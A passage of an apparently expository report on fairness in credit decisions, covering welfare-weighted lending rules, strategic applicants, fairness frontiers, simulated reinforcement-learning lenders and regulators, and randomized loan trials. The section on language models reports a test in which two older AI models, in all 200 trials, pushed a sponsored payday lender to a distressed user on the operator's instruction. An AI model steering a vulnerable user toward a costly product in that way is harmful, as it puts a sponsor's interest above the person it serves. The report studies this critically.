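The rules go wrong because they reward lending without fully accounting for the borrower's gain or loss. Under demographic parity, a lender acts as if it received a fixed bonus for each loan to the minority and paid a fee for each loan to the majority. In the example where the minority ended up at −180, the implied bonus is 40 per loan, whether the borrower expects to gain 21 or lose 15. Equality of opportunity implies a bonus only if the borrower repays, which is closer to the borrower's benefit but still ignores the 60 that a defaulter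 loses.

Both rules look better if the lender's scores underestimate how many minority applicants would repay. Such a lender approves too few of them, so a rule that pushes it to approve more can raise approvals further before it does any harm. Liu and colleagues think this kind of error should count when people argue for fairness rules. That is reasonable, though the lender could also correct its scores.

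### Weighting welfare directly

A more direct approach puts welfare into the objective. Liu and colleagues suggest letting a bank maximise the disadvantaged group's average outcome as long as profit falls by no more than a fixed budget. The best policy is still a threshold, set at the peak of the outcome curve or at the point where the budget runs out, whichever comes first. With a budget of 80, the lender in the five-band example could add the whole 0.8 band, and with 400 it could add the 0.7 band too.

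Rolf and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, use a weight instead of a budget. The lender approves an applicant if

(1 − α) × expected profit + α × expected welfare ≥ 0

where α runs from 0, for profit alone, to 1, for welfare alone. In the 0.8 band, the sum is −4(1 − α) + 12α, which reaches zero at α = 0.25. In the 0.7 band, it is −16(1 − α) + 3α, which reaches zero at α = 0.842. No weight brings in the two lowest bands, because both sides lose there.

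As α rises, the lender moves along the Pareto frontier, and each step gives applicants less per unit of profit lost. Adding the 0.8 band costs 80 in profit and gives applicants 240, or 3 per unit. Adding the 0.7 band costs 320 and gives them 60, or less than 0.2 per unit. A regulator who wanted lenders to do more for applicants would get most of the benefit from the first step.

The same rule restricts lending when harmful loans are profitable, so nobody has to decide in advance whether there is too little credit or too much. If the lender collects 70 from each defaulter, it stops approving the 0.6 band as soon as α is above zero, the 0.7 band when α is above 0.217, and the 0.8 band when α is above 0.833.

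The rule can also distinguish between applicants with the same repayment score. Suppose two applicants each have a 0.8 chance of repaying. One would gain 12 from the loan, and the other would gain 40 because she needs a van for a job she has already been offered. The first gets a loan once α reaches 0.25, and the second once α reaches about 0.09.

All this assumes that the lender knows both numbers, but in practice it has to predict them, and errors can hurt both the lender and applicants. Suppose α is 0.5 and the lender's estimate of each applicant's welfare is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. The errors cancel on average, but the lender now refuses the half of the 0.8 band whose gains it underestimates and approves the half of the 0.7 band whose gains it overestimates. Profit falls from 80 to −40 and welfare from 660 to 570.

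A lender could fix much of this if the predictions were calibrated, meaning that people with a predicted gain of 23 gain 23 on average. In the example, they gain 3. With both scores calibrated, the weighted rule is the best available to a lender that has only those scores, though better scores might improve it. Rolf and colleagues also bound the loss from imperfect scores. The lender makes a wrong decision only if the error in the weighted sum is at least as large as the sum itself, so the average loss cannot exceed the average size of the error.

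The welfare score is the harder of the two to estimate, because a lender cannot check it against its own accounts. Researchers who applied the rule to Nigerian data needed an experiment to estimate it. A higher α therefore puts more weight on the score that the lender knows less about. This uncertainty doesn't justify setting α to zero, since that amounts to predicting that no loan helps or harms anyone.

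Rolf and colleagues also connect their rule to fairness constraints through the implied bonus. Demographic parity is roughly a weighted rule that gives every minority applicant the same positive welfare score and every majority applicant the same negative score. Few people would choose those scores to describe who benefits from a loan.

### Applicants who adapt to the score

In the models so far, applicants do not change their behavior in response to the lender's rule. Real applicants try to look better to the lender. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy Americans open credit lines they may not need in order to raise their scores.

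In one model, a lender publishes its rule and applicants can then pay to change their features. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, so an applicant pays if reaching the cut-off costs her no more than 1. The changes do not affect whether she repays. The lender wants to be accurate, approving those who will repay and refusing those who won't. If nobody could change their features, it would set the cut-off at a repayment probability of 0.5.

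Milli and colleagues measure the harm by the social burden:

B = E[lowest cost of getting approved | the applicant would repay]

The burden is the average effort good applicants need to get the correct decision, counting the full effort even for those who would give up instead. As the lender raises its cut-off above 0.5 to keep out people who have inflated their scores, its accuracy rises to a maximum and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any cut-off that makes the lender more accurate than at 0.5 therefore places a greater burden on good applicants.

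The lender in the earlier example raised its cut-off from 600 to 610 because gaining 10 points cost an applicant as much as the loan was worth. Suppose the true scores of everyone who would repay are spread evenly between 600 and 620. At a cut-off of 600, none of them has to pay to raise their score. At 610, half of them do, and the cost averages a quarter of the loan's value across the whole group. The higher cut-off leaves the lender with fewer borrowers who default, but it imposes this cost on applicants who would have repaid anyway.

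Good applicants don't all bear the same burden. If one group's good applicants had true scores between 600 and 610 and another's all had scores above 610, the first group would bear an average cost of half the loan's value and the second would bear none. If raising a score also cost the first group twice as much, its burden would double. Milli and colleagues prove that the burden can fall disproportionately on a disadvantaged group and that the difference grows as the lender becomes more accurate, and they illustrate this with American credit scores.

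They do not conclude that lenders should ignore gaming. Every cut-off between 0.5 and the most accurate one is a possible compromise between the lender and its applicants, and any higher cut-off is bad for both. A lender should probably compromise most readily on features that are expensive for applicants to supply and add little accuracy.

One of the model's assumptions may make the conflict look harsher than it is. It assumes that applicants respond perfectly, doing exactly what approval requires whenever it is worth it to them. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* proves that this standard assumption leads to extreme rules, with the highest social burden in a broad class of alternative models. A lender whose applicants are less calculating may have no reason to be so strict.

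The other assumption is that adapting never makes anyone a better borrower. But someone who pays down her card balances to impress a lender may become more likely to repay, in which case the effort isn't wasted. Miller, Milli and Hardt, in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, build a causal framework to separate gaming from such improvement. To reward efforts that make repayment more likely, a lender needs to know which features cause repayment and which only correlate with it, and records of past loans are seldom enough to determine this.

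### Frontiers between profit and fairness

Two papers from 2026 examine the trade-off between a decision-maker's utility and fairness across a range of policies, without setting a single fairness rule in advance. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives separate utilities to the lender, the applicants and a social planner, who judges how the applicants' gains are divided between groups. An egalitarian planner wants the groups' average gains to be equal, while a Rawlsian planner, after the philosopher John Rawls, wants the worst-off group's average gain to be as high as possible.

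The choice of planner makes a large difference to the lender. On a German credit dataset, with separate cut-offs for each group, the lender could satisfy a Rawlsian planner and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Removing all inequality for an egalitarian planner left it with less than 75%. Gupta and colleagues also found that the policies that best balanced accuracy and equality of opportunity were often poor choices when measured by utilities. The large difference in the lender's utility supports their view that the people affected should see the whole frontier before anyone picks a policy.

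A policy can produce equality between groups without improving anyone's welfare. If refusal leaves applicants no better or worse off, a lender that refuses everyone achieves perfect equality. A Rawlsian planner would reject that policy if another could make every group better off, so the Rawlsian objective is closer to what applicants want.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) examines the best policies available when the designer may use any rule. For a wide range of fairness measures, every policy on the frontier between fairness and performance applies a cut-off to the probability of repayment, and the cut-off can differ between groups. The position of the frontier depends on the population, the two sides' utilities and the chosen measure of fairness, not on whether engineers adjust the data, the training or the final decisions.

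But sometimes the lender approves people below the cut-off and refuses people above it. This could happen under the terms on which the lender collects 70 from each defaulter. Suppose the lender has to lower a better-off group's average gain to bring it closer to another group's. Lending to a member of the better-off group with a 0.6 chance of repaying costs the lender nothing and lowers the group's total gain by 34. Refusing a member with a 0.9 chance costs the lender 15 and lowers the total by 14. The lender would therefore start by making harmful loans to the risky applicants and, if that were not enough, refuse the safest. This policy is on the frontier between profit and equality, but it is an absurd way to help anyone.

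Gupta and colleagues find that approving some applicants at random beats a fixed cut-off under egalitarian fairness, while Wilms and Heitz find that the best policies involve no randomness. These findings seem to conflict, probably because the fixed rules in the first paper always approve from the top down. If upside-down cut-offs are also allowed, a lottery may bring no further improvement. A lottery still seems less objectionable than an upside-down cut-off.

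Wilms and Heitz think the frontier could be useful in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether a lender could have met its goals with less inequality. An expert would need only the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group to estimate how much better the lender could have done. Selective labels make those probabilities uncertain for people the lender usually refuses. The law may also forbid separate cut-offs by race or sex. Leaving the protected attribute out of the data does not guarantee that every group faces the same cut-off. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a training method that ended up applying separate cut-offs without access to the attribute.

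### When lending changes the next round of applicants

When borrowers apply again, the lender's earlier decision has changed them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) treats the model of Liu and colleagues as one case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the population it is applied to. The paper distinguishes two goals, stability and optimality. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the population it has produced gives the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the population it would produce. A lender that retrains every year may well settle on a stable policy and never find out that a different one would have given it better customers.

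In the five-band example, such a lender could miss a profit from the 0.8 band. Lending to those 20 people on the first terms loses 80, but 16 of them should repay. If repaying raises their chance of repaying the next loan to 0.9, and the lender refuses second loans to the four who defaulted, it makes an average of 8 on each of the 16 second loans, or 128 in all. That leaves it 48 ahead over two rounds. A lender that refused the whole band would have no record of this gain, so its refusal would look correct.

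Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, work out when this happens in general. They add fairness to the lender's objective with a weight λ and find the best policy at each weight for the original population. They then let the loans change people's scores and compare the policies again, each on the population it produced. A policy is dominated if a fairer one now does at least as well both for the lender and on fairness, and strictly better on one of the two.

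The central result concerns applicants exactly at the lender's break-even point. Lending to them costs nothing on average, so only the effect on the next round matters. Those who repay return as better customers, and the lender can refuse those who default. If the break-even repayment probability is 0.833 and an applicant's probability rises to 0.9 after repayment, each such applicant is worth about 6.7 to the lender in the second round. Valdrighi and colleagues consider the case where a disadvantaged applicant at this point would cost the lender less after being approved than after being refused. They prove that, under Rawlsian fairness, every fairness weight below some positive level is then dominated, so ignoring fairness altogether is worse even for the lender.

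Egalitarian fairness requires further conditions, because a lender can also close the gap between the groups by refusing members of the advantaged group, and it then loses their future business. The gain from the disadvantaged group has to outweigh this loss, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the same American credit data, with 500,000 simulated applicants, 12% of them black. A default cost the lender five times what a repayment earned it, which again puts its break-even point at 0.833. A default took 150 points off the borrower's score, and they varied the reward for repaying:

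| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights below this are dominated | Cut-off for black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | about 0.27 | about 550 |

These figures are for Rawlsian fairness. The cut-off for black applicants started at about 655, and the cut-off for white applicants did not change. Under egalitarian fairness, with a reward of 75 points, the lender did best after deployment by giving fairness no weight, because it lost more by refusing more of the white majority than it gained from black applicants.

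The encouraging half of this result calls for caution. The comparison covers only the second round, so it leaves out whatever the lender loses under the fairer policy in the first. This omission hardly matters for applicants just below the break-even point, but it could matter a good deal for a cut-off 100 points lower. A borrower with a better record may also take her next loan from a rival. The simulation assumes that someone whose score rises by 75 points becomes as likely to repay as people who already had the higher score. If repaying a loan improves a borrower's record more than her finances, the lender's future gain is smaller.

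A policy that is better for the lender later on can be worse for borrowers. If repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, the expected score change is positive only when the chance of repayment is above 0.667, so lowering the lender's cut-off modestly from 0.833 should help the newly approved borrowers. If repaying adds only 37.5 points, the chance of repayment must be above 0.8, so the lender can lower its cut-off only slightly before the new loans reduce scores on average.

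The paper's most serious warning is about lenders that judge themselves by accuracy. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which a default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and nothing could raise a score. As the weight on fairness rose, the lender approved more black applicants, many of them defaulted, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. The lender's accuracy-based loss still improved, although a loss based on the results of approved loans did not.

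Accuracy improved because refusing someone who would have repaid counts as an error. Suppose 100 people each have a 0.45 chance of repaying. If the lender refuses them all, it can expect 45 of those refusals to be mistakes in each round. If it approves them all, 55 default, and suppose their chance of repaying another loan drops to 0.1. In the next round, the lender approves the 45 who repaid and refuses the 55 who didn't. It can expect about 25 defaults and between five and six wrongful refusals, or about 30 errors, compared with 45 if it had refused everyone. The lender's predictions improve mainly because the first loans harmed more than half of these people, leaving them unlikely to repay and therefore easier to predict.

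## Simulated lenders and language models: what policies AI systems adopt

Researchers calculate a lender's best policy in the models above, usually over one or two rounds. With more rounds the calculation soon becomes unmanageable, so they use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error in a simulated market. The system makes decisions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards decisions that earn a higher reward. In a simulation, researchers can also test lending rules that they expect to do harm, which they could hardly do with real applicants.

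### Lending as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process models repeated decisions. At each step the system observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. A new state follows, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) uses this kind of process to model a bank that deals with the same applicant repeatedly.

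The state consists of two numbers, α and β, which describe what the bank believes about the applicant's chance of repaying. The bank estimates this chance as α/(α + β), so α is roughly a count of past repayments and β a count of past defaults. If the bank lends, a repayment adds 1 to α and a default adds 1 to β. If it refuses, it learns nothing, but Wen and colleagues still add 0.1 to β because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive loans and become less able to repay.

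An applicant who starts with α = 8.5 and β = 1.5 has an estimate of 0.85. Ten refusals raise β to 2.5 and lower the estimate to 0.77. A bank that first refused him as slightly too risky would now be right to think him much too risky because of its own refusals.

The bank's reward is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk. For a loan of 1 at the interest rate in the simulation, which is about 17.3%, and a repayment probability of p, it comes to

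R = 1.173p − 1 − λ × 1.173 × √(p(1 − p))

The last term is a penalty equal to λ times the standard deviation of the profit. With λ at 0.01, as in the simulation, it raises the bank's break-even probability only from 0.852 to 0.856.

The bank tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for a little less. If nothing else constrains it, the value V of being in state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

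V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here a is the action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads from state s to state s′, and γ is the discount on the future. The best action has the highest total of immediate reward and expected future value.

The future value can justify a loan on which the bank expects to lose. Take an applicant with α = 5 and β = 1, whose estimated chance of repaying is 0.833. The bank expects to lose about 2.2 on a loan of 100, so it would refuse if it considered only this loan. If it instead keeps lending until the first default, it expects to about break even after three rounds and be 23 ahead after ten, leaving aside the discount and the risk penalty, although there are two chances in three that the applicant will have defaulted by then. These loans only help the bank find out who is already a good borrower, whereas those in the work of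 Valdrighi and colleagues made applicants better borrowers.

Wen and colleagues give two ways to find a policy. If the bank knows all the transition probabilities and the number of states is finite, it can solve the problem exactly by linear programming. Otherwise it can use a search that needs only simulated experience. The search draws a batch of candidate policies at random, runs each in the simulator, keeps the best performers, and draws the next batch from policies that resemble them.

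### When every approval counts as a benefit

In the model, the individual has a reward separate from the bank's. The bank maximises its own reward, subject to the requirement that the average individual reward be about equal for the majority and the minority. In the loan example, the individual gets 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so the requirement is a version of demographic parity that covers the whole course of lending.

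Wen and colleagues took most of their figures from American credit scores, with white people as the majority and black, Hispanic and Asian people as the minority. They compared four ways of choosing a policy. A race-blind bank only maximises profit. An "optimistic" bank applies the parity rule as if its decisions never changed the applicants, as an ordinary one-off model would. The third bank takes those changes into account. The fourth, a "conservative" bank, requires parity to hold however the applicants might change, which it can guarantee only by approving everyone at the same rate.

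| Policy | Bank's total reward | Gap between the groups' approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Optimistic | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Accounts for changes in applicants | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 |

The optimistic bank exceeded the permitted gap of 0.10 because its loans and refusals had changed the population its rule was designed for. Under equality of opportunity the pattern was similar but weaker, with gaps of 0.37 for the race-blind bank, 0.11 for the optimistic bank and 0.10 for the bank that allowed for changes. All three earned 10.43.

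Parity appears to cost the bank almost nothing here, but the totals are hard to interpret as money. Wen and colleagues intended the average applicant to be profitable, but with their listed parameters, the average applicant repays about 68% of the time, far below the break-even point. A bank that had to approve everyone at the same rate would then do best to approve nobody and earn nothing, yet the conservative bank's total is 10.00. If every total includes a constant of about 10, parity cost the bank 0.03 of its 0.43 profit, or about 7%. The size of the gaps also depends on the assumed harm from a refusal and on how much the bank knew about each group at the start. Wen and colleagues chose both by intuition because they had no data tracking borrowers over time.

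A larger problem here is that the individual reward counts every approval as good. In the earlier example where the lender collects 70 from each defaulter, a borrower with a 0.6 chance of repaying expects to lose 34. Wen and colleagues' individual reward would count that loan as a gain of 1, the same as a loan to a borrower who expects to gain. By that measure, approving everyone would be the best policy for applicants, although in that example it leaves them 1,800 worse off. A default does count against the borrower later, by making the bank less willing to lend again, but the model leaves out the debt, the fees and the collectors.

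The framework would allow a better reward if a researcher replaced the 1 with the borrower's expected gain, which depends on the state as well as the action. But then a policy that satisfies parity might not exist. Wen and colleagues can guarantee one only when the individual reward depends on the action alone, because the bank can then always approve everyone at the same rate. If some people gain from a loan and others lose, equal approval rates no longer produce equal gains, and in some decision processes no policy can.

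### Eutopia and the applicants who stop applying

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fairness Is Not Static* that researchers should test fairness rules in simulations that run for many steps. Much of the later work on simulated lending starts from this paper, and its environments, which include lending and college admissions, have become a standard benchmark. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) summarise its main lending result in *Simulating Eutopia*. With two groups and a fixed pool of applicants, a single-step analysis failed to predict the long-run outcome. A lender that satisfied equality of opportunity at every step harmed the disadvantaged group over time, while one that maximised profit did not.

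In those simulations the same people keep applying whatever the lender does. Eutopia, a simulator built by Palit and colleagues, drops this assumption. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on a standard dataset of American incomes, so the women start out poorer. Each person asks for a loan of around $30,000 at 18% interest and, if approved, invests it at a return of 35%. A borrower who repays therefore gains 17% of the loan, while one who defaults ends up as wealthy as before and the lender loses the whole loan. The probability of default ranges from 5% for the richest members of each group to 25% for the poorest.

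How often a group applies depends on its wealth and its past approvals:

λ = f(μ) + 0.3 Σ exp(−2(t − tⱼ))

The function f rises with the group's average wealth μ relative to the whole population's. If one group is 10% richer than average and the other 10% poorer, the richer group's base rate is 50% higher. The sum runs over the times tⱼ of past approvals, each of which briefly raises the application rate. A refusal adds nothing, so a group that the lender keeps refusing falls behind in wealth and applies less, which gives the lender fewer chances to find good borrowers in it.

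Palit and colleagues trained some lenders on profit alone and others on profit plus a weighted fairness term. The fairness term used either the share of creditworthy applicants in each group who got a loan or each group's wealth. For either measure, the term could penalise the gap between the groups, reward the total, or reward the result of the worse-off group. The weight on fairness normally rose while the lender was missing its fairness target and fell once the lender met it.

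They also compared two main kinds of learner. A standard learner treats the population's behaviour as given, while a performative learner estimates how its own policy will change who applies and accounts for that when it updates the policy. Each trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps, then lent for another 3,000 while still learning. The figures are averages over ten runs.

The standard learner did badly. Under almost every objective, it ended up approving nearly everyone and made a profit of about 1.1 million in the simulator's units. Lending to everyone is barely profitable because the average default probability is 15% and the lender breaks even at 15.3%. The performative learner did better, and its results depended heavily on its training objective. The table gives the wealth gap in thousands of dollars.

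| Objective of the performative learner | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Never served, men / women | Loans per man / woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.50 | 1,181 | not reported | not reported |
| Profit and equal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 1,087 | 24% / 21% | 318 / 80 |
| Profit and approvals in the worse-treated group | 6.71 | 208 | 26% / 15% | 231 / 191 |
| Profit and equal wealth, adjustable weight | 1.30 | 72 | 0% / 0% | 243 / 227 |
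| Profit and equal wealth, fixed weight | 4.91 | 47 | 1% / 1% | 174 / 161 |
| Profit and wealth of the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0% / 0% | 80 / 790 |

Requiring the lender to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates barely reduced its profit and had little effect. It soon met the rule, the weight on fairness fell to its minimum, and from then on the lender in effect maximised profit. It approved 65% of the applications from each group, so an auditor who looked only at approval rates would have found no fault. But the men had started out richer and applied more often, and they ended up filing about four times as many applications and receiving four times as many loans. By the end, 12% of men and fewer than 2% of women were getting a loan in any one episode.

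An objective that favours a disadvantaged group can create a gap in the opposite direction. The lender that was rewarded for the wealth of the poorer group at first favoured women, who became richer than the men. By then it was approving nearly everyone, and the richer group again applied more often, so women received almost ten times as many loans as men. Penalising the lender for the gap itself avoided this, because the penalty applied whichever group was ahead.

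Palit and colleagues recommend the penalty on the wealth gap and say it keeps two-thirds of the maximum profit. That figure comes from the version with a fixed weight of 1.87, which they chose after seeing how the adjustable weights moved in training. With an adjustable weight, as in the other rows, the lender kept only about a sixth of the profit. It lent to almost everyone who applied, while the fixed-weight lender picked safer applicants at the same rate from both groups.

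Closing the gap also took something from the men. The gaps and growth rates that Palit and colleagues report imply that under profit alone the average woman gained about $320,000 over the whole simulation and the average man about $1.49 million. With the fixed-weight penalty, the figures are about $740,000 and $770,000. Women gained more than twice as much as before and men about half as much, and the average over everyone fell by about a sixth. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight equality gets, which the wealth gap alone can't settle. (A lender that refuses everybody keeps the gap at its starting value of about $13,000, which is smaller than any gap in the table.)

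The case for performative learning is weaker than the table suggests. Palit and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic, a more sophisticated standard learner that does not model the population's response. When it was penalised for the wealth gap, it earned 5.26 million and left a gap of 8, both better than the results of the lender they recommend. They set this learner aside because under most objectives it settled on much the same cut-off, approving the safer half of applicants. Under the other objectives it left gaps above 1,000. The choice of objective therefore made a large difference to this learner too, and a lender may be able to get most of the benefit without predicting its applicants' reactions.

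Averaging across runs also makes some of the results look better than they are. With the adjustable weight, men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, so the differences partly cancelled out in the average. The gap within a typical run was about 252, compared with the 72 in the table. When Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response, the gap within a typical run rose to about 1,200, and the runs varied greatly.

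### What Eutopia's assumptions decide

Several of these findings follow from how Palit and colleagues built the simulator. Most importantly, a default leaves the borrower no poorer, so every loan has a positive expected gain for the applicant, and the best policy for applicants as a whole is to approve everyone. Eutopia can therefore show a profit-seeking lender refusing people who would have gained from a loan, but not one making loans that harm borrowers.

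Adding a cost of default would change the meaning of the "never served" column. In this report's first example, defaulting on a loan of 100 cost the borrower 60. With the same cost in Eutopia, a borrower would gain 17 by repaying and lose 60 by defaulting, and so break even at a default probability of about 0.22. Roughly the poorest 15% of each group are riskier than that, so they would lose on average from every loan. The lenders that equalised approvals never served between 15% and 26% of each group, probably mostly the riskier applicants. Some of these applicants would have been better off without loans, and a lender that served everybody would have harmed them.

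The women start out poorer, but the two groups also have the same spread of default probabilities, so a lender can serve men and women equally without taking on riskier borrowers. This helps to explain how the fixed-weight lender combined near-equal wealth with a good profit. If the poorer group were also riskier, as in the credit-score data that Liu and colleagues used, equal wealth would probably cost the lender more.

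In the simulator, a borrower's probability of default stays the same even as the borrower gets richer. Lending to a poor applicant therefore brings in more applications later but doesn't make the applicant a safer borrower, which removes one of the lender's best reasons to take the risk. This assumption may exaggerate how far the lender's interests diverge from the applicants'.

The assumption that richer groups apply more drives the widening gap. It is plausible if people with money see more opportunities to invest, but many people borrow because they are short of money and stop once they have enough. If applications fell as wealth rose, the poorer group would apply more and the gap might well close by itself. Eutopia is useful for comparing algorithms and objectives, which is the purpose Palit and colleagues propose for it. Its dollar figures are not suitable as forecasts, because they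 describe people who borrow a couple of hundred times at a guaranteed profit whenever they repay.

### Taxing lenders and changing their rewards

In the work described so far, a single lender decides whether to include fairness in its objective. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) instead has lenders maximise profit and trains a regulator to tax them. Its credit market has five competing lenders and consumers from three income groups. Each lender sets a price for each group, and consumers either choose a lender or don't borrow, with probabilities that depend on the prices.

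A lender's tax rate depends on how evenly it attracts customers from the three groups. A flat tax on profit would not change its prices, because the same prices maximize profit before and after tax. A tax with brackets gives the lender a reason to change its prices. A lender taxed at 50% would give up as much as 29% of its pre-tax profit to serve the groups more evenly if doing so lowered its rate to 30%. The regulator learns the rate for each of 20 brackets by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing far from a simple schedule in which fairer lenders pay less. Thibodeau and colleagues also prove that rules for individual lenders limit inequality in the whole market. If each lender's shares of any two income groups differ by at most 5 percentage points, the groups' opt-out rates can differ by at most 25 points in a market with five lenders.

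| Credit market | Lenders' profit | Fairness | Consumers who opt out | "Welfare" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.630 | 0.660 | 17.3% | 0.416 |
| Simple tax schedule | 0.551 | 0.712 | 15.9% | 0.392 |
| Learned tax schedule | 0.622 | 0.767 | 21.8% | 0.477 |
| Lenders collude | 1.000 | 0.709 | 39.5% | 0.709 |

Fairness here is 1 when all income groups opt out at the same rate. The learned tax made the market much fairer at little cost to the lenders, but more people went without credit. Low-income consumers opted out less often than with no tax, while middle- and high-income consumers opted out more often.

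The learned regulator looks successful because its reward defines welfare as the lenders' average after-tax profit multiplied by fairness, which leaves out consumers' own gains. By this measure, the best outcome in the table is a cartel that drives two-fifths of consumers out of the market. The simple tax schedule scores lowest, although it left the fewest people without credit and was fairer than no tax. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their fairness measure can improve while more people are shut out, and suggest measuring consumers' surplus from borrowing instead. The study shows that a learned tax can change what competing lenders do without anyone redesigning their systems. It also shows that a regulator trained on a proxy for welfare can, like a lender, pursue an objective that diverges from consumers' welfare.

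Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, change what the lender's system sees and what it gets rewarded for. An ordinary learner, with no fairness constraint in its training algorithm, should then arrive at a fair policy by itself. They use a measure of how differently two situations turn out under a given policy:

d(i, j) = |R(i) − R(j)| + γ W(i, j)

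Here i and j might be comparable applicants from two groups. R is the system's immediate reward from each, and W measures how far apart their likely next states are, using d itself as the measure of distance. Two applicants are at distance zero if they bring the same reward now and lead to equivalent situations later. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues prove that the two applicants' long-run values to the system can't differ by more than d, so reducing d towards zero across the groups brings those values closer together.

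The method does this by learning a correction to the reward for each group and by adjusting what the system observes, as when a bank overrides an applicant's credit score. Suppose the expected reward from lending is 8 for a typical applicant from one group and -4 for a comparable applicant from another. Adding a correction of 12 for the second applicant would make the two rewards equal. The earlier section described demographic parity as an implied bonus for lending to a minority, and this method makes that bonus part of the reward during training.

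Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues tested the method on the benchmark of D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, and report that it outperformed strong alternatives. Its practical advantage is that an engineer can keep an existing learning algorithm and change only its inputs. But it equalises the system's reward from each group, which may differ from what the applicants get. Two groups can be equally valuable to a lender even if one gains from its loans and the other pays a lot of late fees. The method also depends on somebody wanting the fairer result, because a lender would have to agree to train on a reward that differs from its profit.

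### Language models that are told what the company wants

The simulated lenders above learned by trial and error which decisions earned more reward. A company that uses a language model to serve customers can instead write its interests into the model's instructions, for instance by specifying which products are sponsored. The model then has to weigh those instructions against the customer's interests.

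Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle sponsored recommendations of this kind. In all 200 trials of a May 2026 replication, two older OpenAI models promoted a payday lender (a firm that makes small, short-term, very expensive loans) to a user in distress.

If the trials were independent, 200 without an exception make it unlikely that these models would hold back more than about 1.5% of the time in the same situation. The result is much weaker evidence about other situations, because repeating a test measures how consistent a model is in that test. It also may not hold for the models that companies deploy now. A newer model might have learned to put a vulnerable user first, or it might follow the company's instructions even more faithfully, and only a test of that model would show which.

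Steering a borrower towards a payday loan also differs from deciding on one, because the lender still has to approve the application and the user can ignore the advice. Suppose 20 of 100 users follow the recommendation, but 15 of them would have taken a similar loan anyway. The recommendation then changes the outcome for only five, and its effect on them depends on what they would have done otherwise, such as borrowing from a credit union or asking the landlord for more time. A test that counts recommendations doesn't measure how many users they affect, or how.

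Steering may be harder to police in one respect, because someone whom a chatbot has sent to an expensive lender may never learn that there was a cheaper one, while a refused applicant knows about the refusal and can complain. But its cause is easier to find and remove. An investigator can read the instruction and the company can delete it the same day, whereas the causes of a trained lending policy's decisions are spread across thousands of numerical weights.

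The payday case also involves too much lending, which neither Wen and colleagues' individual reward nor Eutopia can count as harm. A model that promotes the sponsored lender is directly aligned, in Korinek and Balwit's sense, because it does what its operator asked, and making it better at following instructions would not help the borrower.

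## Experiments that approved loans at random

A lender picks borrowers who look safer than the people it refuses, so they would probably have done better even without a loan. Comparing the two groups therefore does not show how the loans affected the borrowers. If a computer decides at random which applicants to approve, the only differences between the two groups are the loan and chance.

Suppose a lender takes 200 applicants whom it would normally refuse and approves 100 of them at random. If 70 of the 100 repay, the lender can estimate that about 70% of all 200 would have repaid, which it could not learn from its ordinary records. If 80 of the approved applicants and 74 of the refused ones have a job a year later, the loans raised employment by about six percentage points. The lender can estimate repayment from the approved applicants alone, but somebody has to interview both groups to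 estimate the effect on employment.

In the South African and Nigerian trials described below, the lottery affected only applicants whom the lender would otherwise have refused, so nobody lost a loan because of the research. This design is easier to justify, but it mostly tests whether the lender lends too little. To find out whether its existing loans do harm, a lender would have to refuse, at random, some applicants it would normally approve.

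### Marginal applicants in South Africa

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with one of South Africa's largest lenders to the working poor. Its standard first loan lasted four months and charged interest of 11.75% a month on the original balance, or about 200% a year. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand owed four payments of 367.50 rand. The median loan was $127, about 40% of the median borrower's monthly income. The lender's managers agreed to the experiment because they suspected that their branches were too strict.

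Between September and November 2004, loan officers at eight branches assessed about 3,000 new applicants. They approved 1,405 and divided the rest into 705 clear refusals, for reasons such as suspected fraud or heavy debts, and 787 marginal ones. Software then picked some of the marginal applicants at random, with a chance of one in two for those with better credit scores and one in four for the others, and instructed the officers to approve them. The applicants did not know about the experiment. Six to twelve months later, a survey firm that also did not know about it interviewed 626 of the 787 households.

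The officers had a financial incentive to avoid risky loans, and they obeyed the instruction to approve only 53% of the time. About 2% of the applicants whom the software left as refusals got a loan anyway. Comparing people who got loans with people who didn't would have brought the officers' judgement back into the comparison. Karlan and Zinman instead compared everyone the software had picked with everyone it hadn't. This difference understates the effect of a loan, because nearly half of the first group never received one. Dividing by the difference in the share who got loans corrects for that:

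effect of a loan = (average outcome if picked − average outcome if not picked) / (share with a loan if picked − share with a loan if not picked)

The denominator is about 0.53 − 0.02, or roughly half, so the effect on people who actually borrowed is about twice the difference between the groups.

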